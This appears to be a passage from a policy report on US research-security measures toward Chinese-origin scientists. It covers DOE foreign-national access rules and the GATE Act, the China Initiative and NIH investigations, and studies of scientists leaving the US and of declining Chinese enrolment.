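The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved on 31 March, sets the current rules. For each non-citizen, the laboratory must record what the person will work on, where, and which of the department's programmes will benefit. It must also check whether the work needs an export licence and compare the work with a "risk matrix" of sensitive technologies. For people from countries on the department's sensitive list, counterintelligence staff must also complete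 "indices checks", generally before the person starts. Only a US citizen may approve a request.

The strictest checks apply to people from "countries of risk", such as China and Russia, who want to work on a technology that the matrix restricts. The head of the responsible field office must first agree to pursue the request. The laboratory must then explain how the United States would benefit, and an under secretary or their designee makes the decision. Researchers who come to use a shared instrument under a standard user agreement do not go through the matrix review, but Chinese users still need indices checks before they get access.

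The department's definition of a foreign national is wider than the one in export law. Berkeley Lab, a laboratory in California that does unclassified research, explains that the rules cover permanent residents but not naturalised citizens. It must complete the reviews in advance for anyone who was born in a sensitive country, is a citizen of one or is affiliated with one. An affiliation alone can be enough. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, written for the previous version of the order, gives the example of someone from a non-sensitive country working on behalf of a university in a country of risk. The laboratory must process that person as a country-of-risk national.

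The Department of Energy recommends filing an access request 45 days before the start date. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days, and reported in August 2026 that reviews for people from sensitive countries were taking almost that long. The lab can't speed them up. Each visit needs its own approval, even for someone cleared before.

The two months' notice is a bigger problem in hiring than for visits planned half a year ahead, where it matters little. An on-site job interview counts as a visit, so a candidate may have to wait for one approval before the interview and, if the process starts late, for another before starting work. Berkeley Lab suggests that hiring managers interview by video in the meantime. Remote employees also need approval, and everyone on the programme must pass a new review every two years to keep their job. Employees from countries of risk can no longer host visitors from any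 sensitive country, so a Chinese scientist at the laboratory has to find a colleague to host a collaborator from Beijing.

In a section of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, Congress said that background reviews of visitors from sensitive countries should take no more than 15 days. This limit is not binding and applies only to the weapons laboratories, but Berkeley Lab takes about four times as long to admit people to less sensitive work.

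### Bans already in force

A ban has since replaced the review for four nationalities at the weapons laboratories. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, as well as those of nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. The energy secretary or the head of the nuclear security agency can make an exception if they certify to Congress that it serves national security.

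The Biden administration had objected to a House version of this ban. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) quotes the administration's warning that the measure would severely limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of weapons. The White House also argued that the existing screening was designed to keep visitors away from protected information.

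Other science agencies have restricted access without waiting for a new law. NASA reportedly locked Chinese nationals, including those with valid US visas, out of its computer systems and meetings from 5 September 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025). A new policy at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory strong in quantum physics, applies to non-citizens from every country. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that it limits their stay to three years, including time already spent there. Researchers at NIST were looking for new projects and jobs, and some were looking to move to another country.

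### How many Chinese nationals use the laboratories

In June 2026 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, published Energy Department figures for fiscal 2025 in a letter to the energy secretary. The letter, *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, counts the following for Chinese nationals:

- about 1,900 short-term visits
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
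- about 2,100 people in formal employment
- more than 5,000 uses of the shared user facilities, in person or remotely.

Adding these figures together would not give the number of people, because one scientist can make several visits. The total would also count a remote session on an instrument the same as a two-year post.

Earlier counts are also hard to interpret. The Senate Intelligence Committee said that the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) repeats a figure of 28,028 Chinese visitors between September 2021 and August 2024, but also calls the visits "trips", so the figure may include repeat visits. Ambrose presumes that many of those counted in 2023 were using shared scientific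 instruments, which fits the 2025 figures. The senators wrote that the department had not substantially reduced the exposure. Because the counting methods differ so much, the published figures cannot show whether access rose or fell.

The letter includes neither the number of refusals nor the number of Chinese employees who are permanent residents. The second number matters for the law the senators want.

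### The GATE Act

Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025, and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August 2026. The bill would extend the ban from the weapons laboratories to all 17 national laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. Citizens and permanent residents would be exempt, according to Harrigan's office (*Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories*, 2026). The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's intelligence officials and the FBI, if the benefits to the United States outweighed the risks. The department would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

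The bill covers visitors and "assignees". The Senate text of the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines an assignee as anyone who has or is seeking approval for more than 30 consecutive days of access to a laboratory's premises, information or technology. That seems broad enough to include employees and people who only log in remotely. The Free Beacon, which obtained a copy of the House bill, reports that people who already have approval would lose it.

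For the four researchers in the earlier example, the rules compare as follows.

| Researcher | Current review at most laboratories | Current ban at weapons laboratories | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-born US citizen | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chinese-born permanent resident | Full review before starting | Barred if still a Chinese citizen | Exempt |
| Chinese doctoral student on a visa | Full review before starting | Barred | Barred without a waiver |
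| Canadian working for a Chinese university | Reviewed as if Chinese | Barred only if counted as an agent of China | Not covered |

Neither bill has become law. Cotton's office said in June 2026 that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the Senate version. In late August, AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the House bill, listed no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction on 13 August. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. A similar proposal got further in 2024, when the Senate Intelligence Committee approved it 17 to 0, but that year's defence act did not include it.

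The sponsors gave their reasons at a February 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). They cited the general danger of espionage and stressed that Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over what they know. Cotton added that China and Russia do not give American scientists comparable access.

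Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the science laboratories in the first Trump administration, made a more practical argument. He had required senior officials to approve Chinese visitors, but he believed his successors had delegated much of this to lower levels. He wanted the law to forbid access by default and require officials to justify each exception. But his argument is about who makes the decision, which the department could change without a ban. The 2026 order already sends the most sensitive requests to an under secretary, although it allows a designee to decide.

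No current laboratory director testified, but the department had said in 2024 that the earlier proposal would have "a significant impact" on the laboratories. Geraldine Richmond, Dabbar's successor under President Biden, agreed that the threat from China had grown but asked for balance, noting that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians in the United States were born abroad. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, warned that excluding foreign researchers would benefit China as much as ignoring the problem. She proposed a fast lane for researchers who accept agreed standards of conduct.

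Richmond's figure shows how much American science depends on immigrants, but it overstates what the GATE Act would put at risk. Most foreign-born scientists come from countries the bill does not cover, and many of the others are citizens or permanent residents. The bill would mainly exclude students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors early in their American careers, plus those of the 2,100 Chinese employees who do not have a green card.

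## The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The licences, visa checks and laboratory bans described above mostly do not apply to US citizens, but the China Initiative's defendants included tenured professors who had been citizens for years. The Initiative was a prosecution programme, so it examined scientists after they had done their work. NIH, the medical research funder, ran a less public inquiry at the same time, and more scientists lost their jobs through that inquiry than the Justice Department convicted.

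### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Justice Department launched the initiative on 1 November 2018 under its National Security Division, according to the law firm Skadden's client note *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The stated goal was to find and prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government). The department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade-secret cases had some link to China. Both figures describe cases that prosecutors had already brought, so they do not measure how common theft is among researchers with ties to China.

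The initiative set priorities for prosecutors and the FBI but created no new crimes. In 2020, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. A case could begin with a company's complaint about a departing engineer, a border search, or a funding agency that noticed a foreign post missing from a grant application. Agents also looked for cases themselves. At the trial of Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, the FBI agent in charge testified that the case grew out of an online search that suggested Hu had links to a Chinese talent programme. The FBI watched Hu for nearly two years and found no spying. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which is not allowed to fund bilateral work with China.

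Many academic cases took a similar turn, partly because of what the law requires prosecutors to prove. For economic espionage, they must show that the defendant took a trade secret and knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. University scientists usually plan to publish their results, so they have few trade secrets to steal. A disclosure case needs little more than a grant form and a foreign contract missing from it. Prosecutors can charge the omission as a false statement, or as wire fraud on the theory that the scientist obtained the grant by deceit. They must still prove that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission was "material", meaning it could have influenced the funder's decision. Several cases failed on those points.

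### What the cases came to

The Justice Department never defined what made something a China Initiative case and never published full data, as Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, complained in a letter to colleagues. The best public count comes from a database that Guo, Aloe and Hao built for MIT Technology Review in 2021 from court records and the department's own announcements. It contains 77 cases against about 150 defendants:

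| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft | 19 of 77 | 25% |
| Cases about research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties to China | 23 of 77 | 30% |
| Individual defendants of Chinese heritage | 130 of 148 | 88% |
| Defendants convicted by late 2021 | – | About a quarter |

The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts, and their cases remained open. The research cases are a better test of the prosecutions, since most of those defendants were in the United States and could stand trial. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers whom they had accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. Hu's first trial ended in a hung jury, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case against Gang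 Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They won some of the research cases, including the one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese heritage. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying about his role in a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences.

The 88% figure does not by itself prove that investigators chose people by ethnicity. The programme selected for links to China, and Chinese recruiters may well concentrate on scientists of Chinese origin, as the initiative's supporters argue. A fair test would compare scientists of Chinese and other heritage who had omitted the same kind of tie from the same kind of form, but nobody outside government has the data to do that.

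When the Justice Department ended the programme, the head of its National Security Division emphasised espionage rather than grant fraud in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). Olsen said that the department had prosecuted four espionage cases involving China in recent years, and that Chinese agents had been caught stealing semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds. He believed that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions. He gave no count of convictions or dismissals.

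Without an official count, members of Congress have quoted figures that cannot all be right. The Congressional Record's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2024* (2024) records a House debate in which Lance Gooden, a Republican who wanted to revive the initiative, put the total at eight convictions, far below the database's figure. Hank Johnson, a Democrat, wrongly said there had been none for economic espionage or trade secrets. *Illegal Ties to China*, a list of cases by the National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, includes a hospital researcher who went to prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets and sell them in China. Gooden also told the House that the department's review had found no case of bias. Olsen did not go that far in his speech, and he described the review's purpose as "forward-looking".

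### The NIH letters

NIH had no power to prosecute anyone, but it could put pressure on universities. A federal research grant normally goes to the university rather than to the scientist, so the university is responsible for how its staff spend the money and what they disclose. From late 2018 NIH used that relationship to start inquiries in four steps:

1. NIH staff compared a scientist's grant applications with other evidence of foreign ties, such as the affiliations and funding that the scientist's papers listed.
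2. NIH emailed the university, named the scientist and asked it to investigate.
3. The university questioned the scientist, searched records and reported back.
4. NIH and the university settled the consequences. The university might remove the scientist from a grant, promise to keep them off new applications, or end their employment.

*Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), an investigation for *Science*, describes how abruptly the position of Chinese-born faculty changed. Universities had spent years praising them for their work with colleagues in China. Then NIH sent emails to some 100 institutions, most commonly alleging that a scientist was using part of a grant for work in China through an undisclosed affiliation.

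Mervis found that NIH had named 246 scientists, of whom 103, or 42%, had lost their jobs. Most of the scientists were tenured, and 81% identified as Asian. More than a fifth could not apply for new NIH funding for up to four years, and nearly two-thirds were removed from existing grants.

The toll rose over time:

| Source | Scientists investigated | Lost their posts |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for 2018 to 2020 | 189, at 87 institutions | At least 54 |
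| Mervis, to early 2023 | 246 | 103 |
| NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative* | Not given | 112 |

Between the first two counts, the number of scientists under investigation grew by 57, and the number who had lost their posts grew by 49. Most of those 49 were probably already under investigation in 2020, while their universities decided what to do. Early counts of an inquiry like this will therefore understate how many scientists lose their posts.

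Universities found nothing to support NIH's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases, about 6%, so NIH could argue that it was usually right. But a confirmed omission can be anything from a hidden second salary to an honorary title that nobody had thought worth listing. CSIS points out that enforcement had been poor before 2018, universities had not supervised disclosure well, and scientists in some fields had been under pressure to expand their foreign collaborations. Some scientists were therefore punished for practices that their employers had tolerated or encouraged.

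The NIH process also lacked the protections of a trial, where prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, in public, to people with no stake in the result. The university acted as investigator and judge while depending on NIH, which had made the accusation, for much of its research income. A professor who resigned under that pressure could not later point to an acquittal, even if the omission was an honest mistake.

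The inquiries outlasted the China Initiative. According to NIH data reported by The Daily Northwestern (2025), about 90% of the foreign-interference cases in which NIH contacted a university between 2018 and October 2024 concerned China. The student newspaper also reports that the National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 others between 2019 and October 2023, mostly over Chinese ties. NIH has since acknowledged the "difficult climate" its investigations created but, according to NextShark, stopped short of apologising.

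### The case of Gang Chen

Chen, a mechanical engineer who studies how heat moves through very small structures, was born in China and became a US citizen. He had taught at MIT since 2001 when federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. The complaint alleged wire fraud, failure to report a foreign bank account and a false statement on a tax return. The alleged fraud was hiding ties to China when he applied for an Energy Department grant.

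Chen's colleagues objected almost at once. Earlier cases, including Lieber's, had drawn no such response, according to The Wire China. MIT's president publicly explained that part of the Chinese funding prosecutors mentioned came from an agreement between a university in Shenzhen and MIT itself. MIT put Chen on paid leave and paid for his defence. His laboratory closed, and his students and postdoctoral researchers moved to other groups.

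A year later the government dropped all the charges against Chen. Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022), another law firm analysis, reports that prosecutors admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Energy Department officials had reportedly told them that the grant application had not required him to disclose the ties in question. If so, asking the department before the arrest could have prevented the case.

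Chen went back to work, but he later moved into a different field of research. The direct costs fell on several parties:

- Chen lost a year of research and lived for that year with the prospect of prison.
- His students and postdocs, whom nobody had accused of anything, had to find new supervisors and in some cases new projects.
- MIT paid a professor who could not work, and lawyers to defend him.
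- Taxpayers funded both the investigation and the research that it interrupted.
- Chen's old field lost a leading specialist. The net loss to science is smaller than that, since he went on working elsewhere.

Most researchers facing charges like Chen's would probably fare worse. He had a rich employer that supported him, and in 2026 he still held the named chair he had when he was arrested. The University of Tennessee, by contrast, dismissed Hu before his trial and offered him his job back only after his acquittal.

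### The defence of the programme

Supporters of the initiative point out that the thefts were real. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported cases, excluding about 50 attempts to smuggle weapons or controlled technology to China. Where the researchers could identify a motive, 38% of incidents targeted military technology and 48% commercial technology. There was also reason to look at scientists. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, traces China's state recruitment of scientists abroad back to 1950 and argues that economic espionage was a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, which China launched in 2008 to draw researchers and their work to the country.

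But the CSIS survey also shows that little of the problem was in university departments. Of the actors it identified, 45% were employees of the Chinese military or government. Better checks of grant forms would not have stopped hackers working for the military in China.

Non-disclosure was also real, as the NIH figures show, and it matters even when nobody steals anything. A funder that doesn't know a scientist has a second laboratory in Wuhan can't tell whether China has already paid for the same work, or whether the scientist has time for both jobs. This is a good reason to enforce disclosure rules but a weaker reason to prosecute, because a funder can deal with most omissions by correcting the form, recovering the money or suspending the grant.

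The remaining argument is deterrence, since a few prosecutions may persuade thousands of scientists to fill in their forms properly and may make Chinese recruiters' offers less attractive. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In the 2024 debate Gooden said that there had been only two convictions in the two years after the programme ended, and his colleague Ben Cline said that the department had opened no new economic espionage cases in 2022. They took this as a sign that enforcement had collapsed, but it could equally mean that fewer people were stealing or that cases take years to build. Fear of prosecution also discourages lawful work. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* (2023) reports that it had deterred some of the scientists surveyed from applying for federal grants.

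Some people who take the Chinese threat very seriously think prosecution was the wrong way to address it. Stoff (2025), who founded a non-profit centre for research security, told the Senate that by focusing on criminal cases, the government overlooks most threats to research, particularly in its early stages. On this view, the China Initiative was too narrow to protect much, and it was also too harsh on the people it caught.

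### Why the Justice Department ended it

Olsen reviewed the programme after he took over the National Security Division, and on 23 February 2022 he announced its end. He still called the Chinese government's conduct more brazen and damaging than ever, borrowing the FBI director's words, but he objected to grouping cases under the label "China Initiative". He said this had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or viewed people with family ties there differently. He thought the perception harmed security as well as civil rights, because it alienated the communities that Beijing itself targets. He also cited scientists' fears of a "chilling atmosphere" and the need to counter Russia, Iran and North Korea.

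The changes in procedure mattered more to researchers than the change of name. The National Security Division would supervise academic cases directly. Before bringing charges, it would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, along with any link to national or economic security, and consider civil or administrative remedies instead. Scientists who voluntarily corrected an old disclosure and resolved the matter with their funder would be less likely to face prosecution. If the department had applied these tests in 2020, it probably would not have charged Chen.

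Some existing cases continued. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering educators' magazine, reported that the programme was by then so controversial that prosecutors in two trials tried to bar any mention of it in court. The prosecutors expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy.

### Attempts to revive it

Republicans in Congress have tried to revive the China Initiative through both the budget and a separate bill. The budget attempt came to a vote first, in September 2025, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to re-establish an office against Chinese espionage in business and academia, according to Samson (2026), in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The committee called the decision to end the initiative "deeply irresponsible". Chu, Hirono and 22 other members objected that the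 department had continued to pursue Chinese espionage without the initiative. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter against the plan, according to *Community Victory* (2026), a statement by the Asian American Scholar Forum, one of the groups that organised the opposition. Congress removed the passage in January 2026.

The separate bill is still pending. Gooden introduced it in February 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee approved an amended version 14 to 9 in March 2026, according to *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. It reached the House calendar in June. A Senate bill of the same name has been in committee since February 2025, according to PolicySoup's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act of 2025*. Like the GATE Act, both bills face a deadline of early January 2027.

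The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025) would set up a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, for six years. Its resources would be separate from those for work on other hostile states. Its tasks would include developing a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", including researchers in laboratories and universities. The bill defines these as people who are not professional spies but who collect sensitive technology or information on behalf of a foreign government or for its benefit. The last phrase could be read broadly, since much useful research benefits several governments at once.

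Gooden describes the bill as neutral on race and nationality, and its text does not mention ethnicity. But it also contains none of Olsen's tests for academic cases. The attorney general would have to report to Congress each year on ten subjects, including Chinese drones and economic losses from theft. The ten subjects do not include dropped charges, acquittals or the effect on researchers, so Congress could not tell from these reports whether the new programme was repeating the failures of the old one.

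Investigations may be increasing even without a new law. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China. Seth (2026) reported in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, for the South China Morning Post, that some of Fisher's clients had had their homes searched and others had been stopped at the border. Fisher sees only the people who hire him. He said most of the investigations had not led to charges, and those that never do will not appear in any count of prosecutions, though the researchers will still have had to pay for lawyers.

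## Researchers who left and students who did not come

The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries directly affected a few hundred people. Tens of thousands of researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States. If fear of being investigated drove away 1% of them, the loss would be comparable to that from the cases.

Few Chinese scientists used to leave after training in America. CSET analyzed about 55,000 people from China who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015. In early 2017, 90% of them were still in the United States, compared with 77% of all international graduates (reported in Axios, 2022).

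### Counting the scientists who moved

In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) tracked departures using the addresses scientists give on their papers. They searched a publications database for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames and kept those whose first paper came from a US institution. They counted an author who later switched from a US address to one abroad as having left. This method misses people who changed their surname or gave up research. It also dates each move late, because papers take months or years to appear.

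*PNAS* published the study in 2023 with updated counts. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of that version from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. The supplement, which Chemistry World quotes, puts the departure rate 75% higher in the last three years, after the China Initiative began.

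The 75% increase comes from a before-and-after comparison with no comparison group. It is based on the number of Chinese-origin scientists who left, not the share, so it would grow as their number in the country grew. Xie and colleagues also point out that the rise began well before 2018.

Their preprint gives yearly figures for moves to China alone. Across all fields, these total 490 in 2012, 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. The totals grew by 46%, then 49%, then 40%, so growth was slowest in the three years after the launch. The published counts are higher, at about 1,760 moves to China in 2021, so the preprint doesn't refute the 75% figure. But the size of the jump evidently depends on the version of the data and the destinations included.

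The preprint also gives rough evidence that the NIH inquiries were not the main cause of moves to China. Between 2018 and 2021, moves grew by 22% in the life sciences, where the inquiries should have had the most effect, but by more than 50% in engineering and computing and in mathematics and the physical sciences. The inquiries may still have mattered for senior people. Among life scientists, the return rate rose for experienced researchers after 2019 but slowed for junior ones, and most of the scientists NIH named had tenure.

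### What scientists told the surveys

Most Chinese-origin scientists stayed in the United States. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 of them, nearly all in tenured or tenure-track posts, between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers
- 65% worried about collaborating with China
- 61% had thought about leaving the country
- 45% of those who had held a federal grant wished to avoid applying for one
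- 42% were afraid to conduct research
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

The 72% consists of 51% who felt unsafe and 21% who were unsure. Government investigations were the most common reason for feeling unsafe (67%), followed closely by anti-Asian hate and violence (65%), which no change to research screening would remove. The answers about grants relate more directly to enforcement. Of the 445 people who wished to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Senior professors, engineers and computer scientists were the most likely to want to avoid grants, while junior faculty were more likely to think of leaving.

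The survey's authors advise caution. They used a convenience sample, surveying people they could reach instead of drawing names at random. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists set up in response to Gang Chen's arrest, sent the questionnaire through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received it. People who felt affected by the China Initiative were probably more likely to reply, and respondents, who knew the survey's purpose, may have answered to suit it. Both biases would exaggerate the harm.

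Xie and colleagues compared their results with two surveys from the summer of 2021, by teams at the universities of Michigan and Arizona:

| | Xie and colleagues | Michigan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,304 faculty | 295 faculty at five universities | 1,060 faculty, postdocs and students with Chinese surnames |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8%, including non-Chinese respondents |
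| Safety | 51% felt unsafe | 59% did not feel safe | 51% feared US government surveillance |
| Had considered avoiding federal grants | 34% of all respondents | 28% | Different question |
| Had thought of moving to Asia | 46% | 32% | Different question |
| Had thought of moving elsewhere | 47% | 26% | Different question |

The authors consider the three surveys remarkably consistent. The answers about safety are, but the Michigan survey, which had by far the highest known response rate, found many fewer people thinking of moving, so the 61% may be too high. Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, and Xie and colleagues say that the number who have returned to China is very small relative to the whole group.

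Grant applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, but by 28% among Asian American scientists. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the initiative can explain only part of the difference.

### A decline that began in 2016

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in May 2025, did use comparison groups, and most of its estimates use difference-in-differences. It treats 2016 as the start of the tensions because anti-China rhetoric rose sharply in that year's presidential campaign. Its data end in 2019, before the pandemic.

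For careers, the study used CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post them in a standard format. The CVs covered 129,223 people who started a doctorate anywhere in the world between 2008 and 2019, and 50,890 who finished a US degree and took a job. For output, the study used a publications database to match 45,177 US-based researchers with Chinese names to 228,139 others with similar publication records, career lengths and foreign co-authors. Software inferred ethnicity from names, so the Chinese group includes American citizens and people from third countries.

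| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a US doctorate | Students with Chinese names | Other doctoral students | 3.5 percentage points lower (15%) |
| Taking a first job in the US after a US degree | Graduates with Chinese names | Other graduates | 3.6 points lower (4%) |
| Papers by US-based researchers | Researchers with Chinese names | Matched researchers with other names | 8–11% fewer, depending on the measure |
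| US-based researchers who stopped publishing | Researchers with Chinese names | Matched researchers with other names | 10% higher rate |
| Papers by China-based researchers | Those who had relied on US science | Those who had relied on UK science | No significant change |
| References in papers from China | References to US papers | References to UK papers | 1.4 points lower |
| References to papers from China | US papers | UK papers | No significant change |

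The 15% is relative to the rate for all students in the sample, not the rate among Chinese students, which is not given in the paper. About 24% of all the students, from every country, started their doctorate in the United States, and 3.5 points is 15% of that. By the paper's estimate, 5,760 Chinese nationals who would otherwise have started US doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. Taking 15% of the roughly 6,900 Chinese students who had been starting each year gives a loss of about 4,100 over the four years.

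The fall was larger, at 5.7 points, among students from the top tenth of universities. Most of the missing students seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries, where enrolment rose by 2.2 points. Enrolment in China did not rise. The share of Indian students in US programmes did not rise either, so Indian applicants had not simply taken the missing students' places. The two groups of students had followed parallel trends before 2016, which supports the comparison. However, ORCID users publish more and win more grants than other academics.

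The 10% higher exit rate refers to researchers who stopped publishing, not those who left the country. The paper's estimate of their number is 1,858. The 10% figure is weaker than the other estimates because it compares the two groups without subtracting any earlier difference between them. If researchers with Chinese names had always been somewhat more likely to move into industry, for example, the 10% would include that difference.

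The loss of output was clearer. Active researchers with Chinese names published an estimated total of about 92,000 fewer papers by the end of 2019 than they otherwise would have, though this figure may be too high because it treats every paper as having a single author. Scientists in China cited less American work, especially recent work of the highest impact, but their own output did not fall significantly.

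### Formal rules or perceived hostility

Flynn and colleagues think that most of this was a chilling effect, caused by perceived hostility more than by formal rules. They give five reasons:

- **Timing.** The changes began in 2016, but the main measures against Chinese researchers date from 2018.
- **People without ties to China.** Output fell as much among researchers who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or past addresses as among those who did. It also fell by about 5% among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, who are probably mostly Chinese-Americans. US doctorates became less popular even among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China.
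- **Local politics.** Enrolment fell at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones, although federal rules are the same in both. At one university in a Republican-leaning state, Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to others. At one in a Democratic-leaning state, they did not fall.
- **Visas.** Refusals of student visas did not jump in 2016 for Chinese applicants relative to others.
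- **Fear.** In the Arizona survey, 51% of Chinese scientists feared government surveillance, compared with 12% of non-Chinese scientists. US teams with Chinese-origin members also began to cite less research from China.

The evidence on people without ties to China is the most convincing, because no visa rule or export licence applies to a Chinese-American citizen. The application figures are much more limited, because they come from only two universities.

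The timing argument is incomplete because prosecutions began before the China Initiative. Chemistry World describes the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physics professor who was arrested and accused of spying in 2015 before the government dropped the case. Cases like his could have frightened scientists by 2016 even without the campaign rhetoric. That rhetoric doesn't fit the timing perfectly either, because most students who started in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, before either party had chosen its candidate.

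Flynn and colleagues suggest that Chinese-origin professors recruit many of their assistants from China, so some of their lost output may be due to fewer students coming rather than to fear.

Students may also worry about different things from their professors. Chinese graduate students told researchers writing for the Council on Foreign Relations that the China Initiative did not concern them much, even while it was running, and that they were more frustrated by growing limits on Chinese citizens' access to research funding, internships and fellowships. This makes sense, because prosecutors examine grant forms, which professors sign, and the limits on internships affect students directly.

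No single measure can therefore account for the 15%. By 2018, Chinese students' chance of starting a US doctorate, relative to other students, was already five points lower than in 2015. The visa limits of June 2018 and the China Initiative of November 2018 may have deepened this decline. The deemed-export rules had existed for many years. Proclamation 10043, which bars some Chinese graduate students, came in 2020, so these figures do not include its effects.

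The estimates therefore measure the harm from the whole deterioration in relations, and nobody has worked out how much of it each rule caused. This makes it hard to predict how much harm one more nationality check would do. It might add little to the hostility people already perceive, or it might put off many people it does not cover, including US citizens. For the same reason, repealing a rule might not bring students back.

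### AI researchers and computer science professors

Engineers and computer scientists were among the most fearful groups in the survey by Xie and colleagues, so one might expect many AI researchers to have left. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that most had not. The two researchers, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, went back to a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. Six years later:

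- 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies and 40 who were professors
- 10 had moved to Chinese companies or universities
- 3 had moved to other countries.

This is close to the historical stay rate of about 90%. With only 100 people, the margin of error is six or seven points either way, and there is no comparison group of AI researchers from other countries. These people had already succeeded in a field where American companies pay very well, so their choices are weak evidence of what a Chinese postdoc in biology would do if their job depended on a federal grant.

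The few who returned tended to be prominent. One of them, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes some of the best open-weight models.

Sheehan and Zhuang are more worried about new arrivals. In 2019, 29% of the authors sampled at NeurIPS were of Chinese origin. Of those, 56% worked or studied at US institutions and 37% did so in China. By 2022, nearly half of the authors were of Chinese origin. Between those years, the share of all authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the share at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%.

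The 2022 data do not show how many Chinese-origin authors were working in China, but the number can be roughly estimated. If almost everyone at a Chinese institution was of Chinese origin, as the 2019 figures imply, then more than half of Chinese-origin authors were in China by 2022. The rest worked abroad and made up about a fifth of all authors, slightly more than in 2019. China was producing many more top AI researchers and keeping most of the increase.

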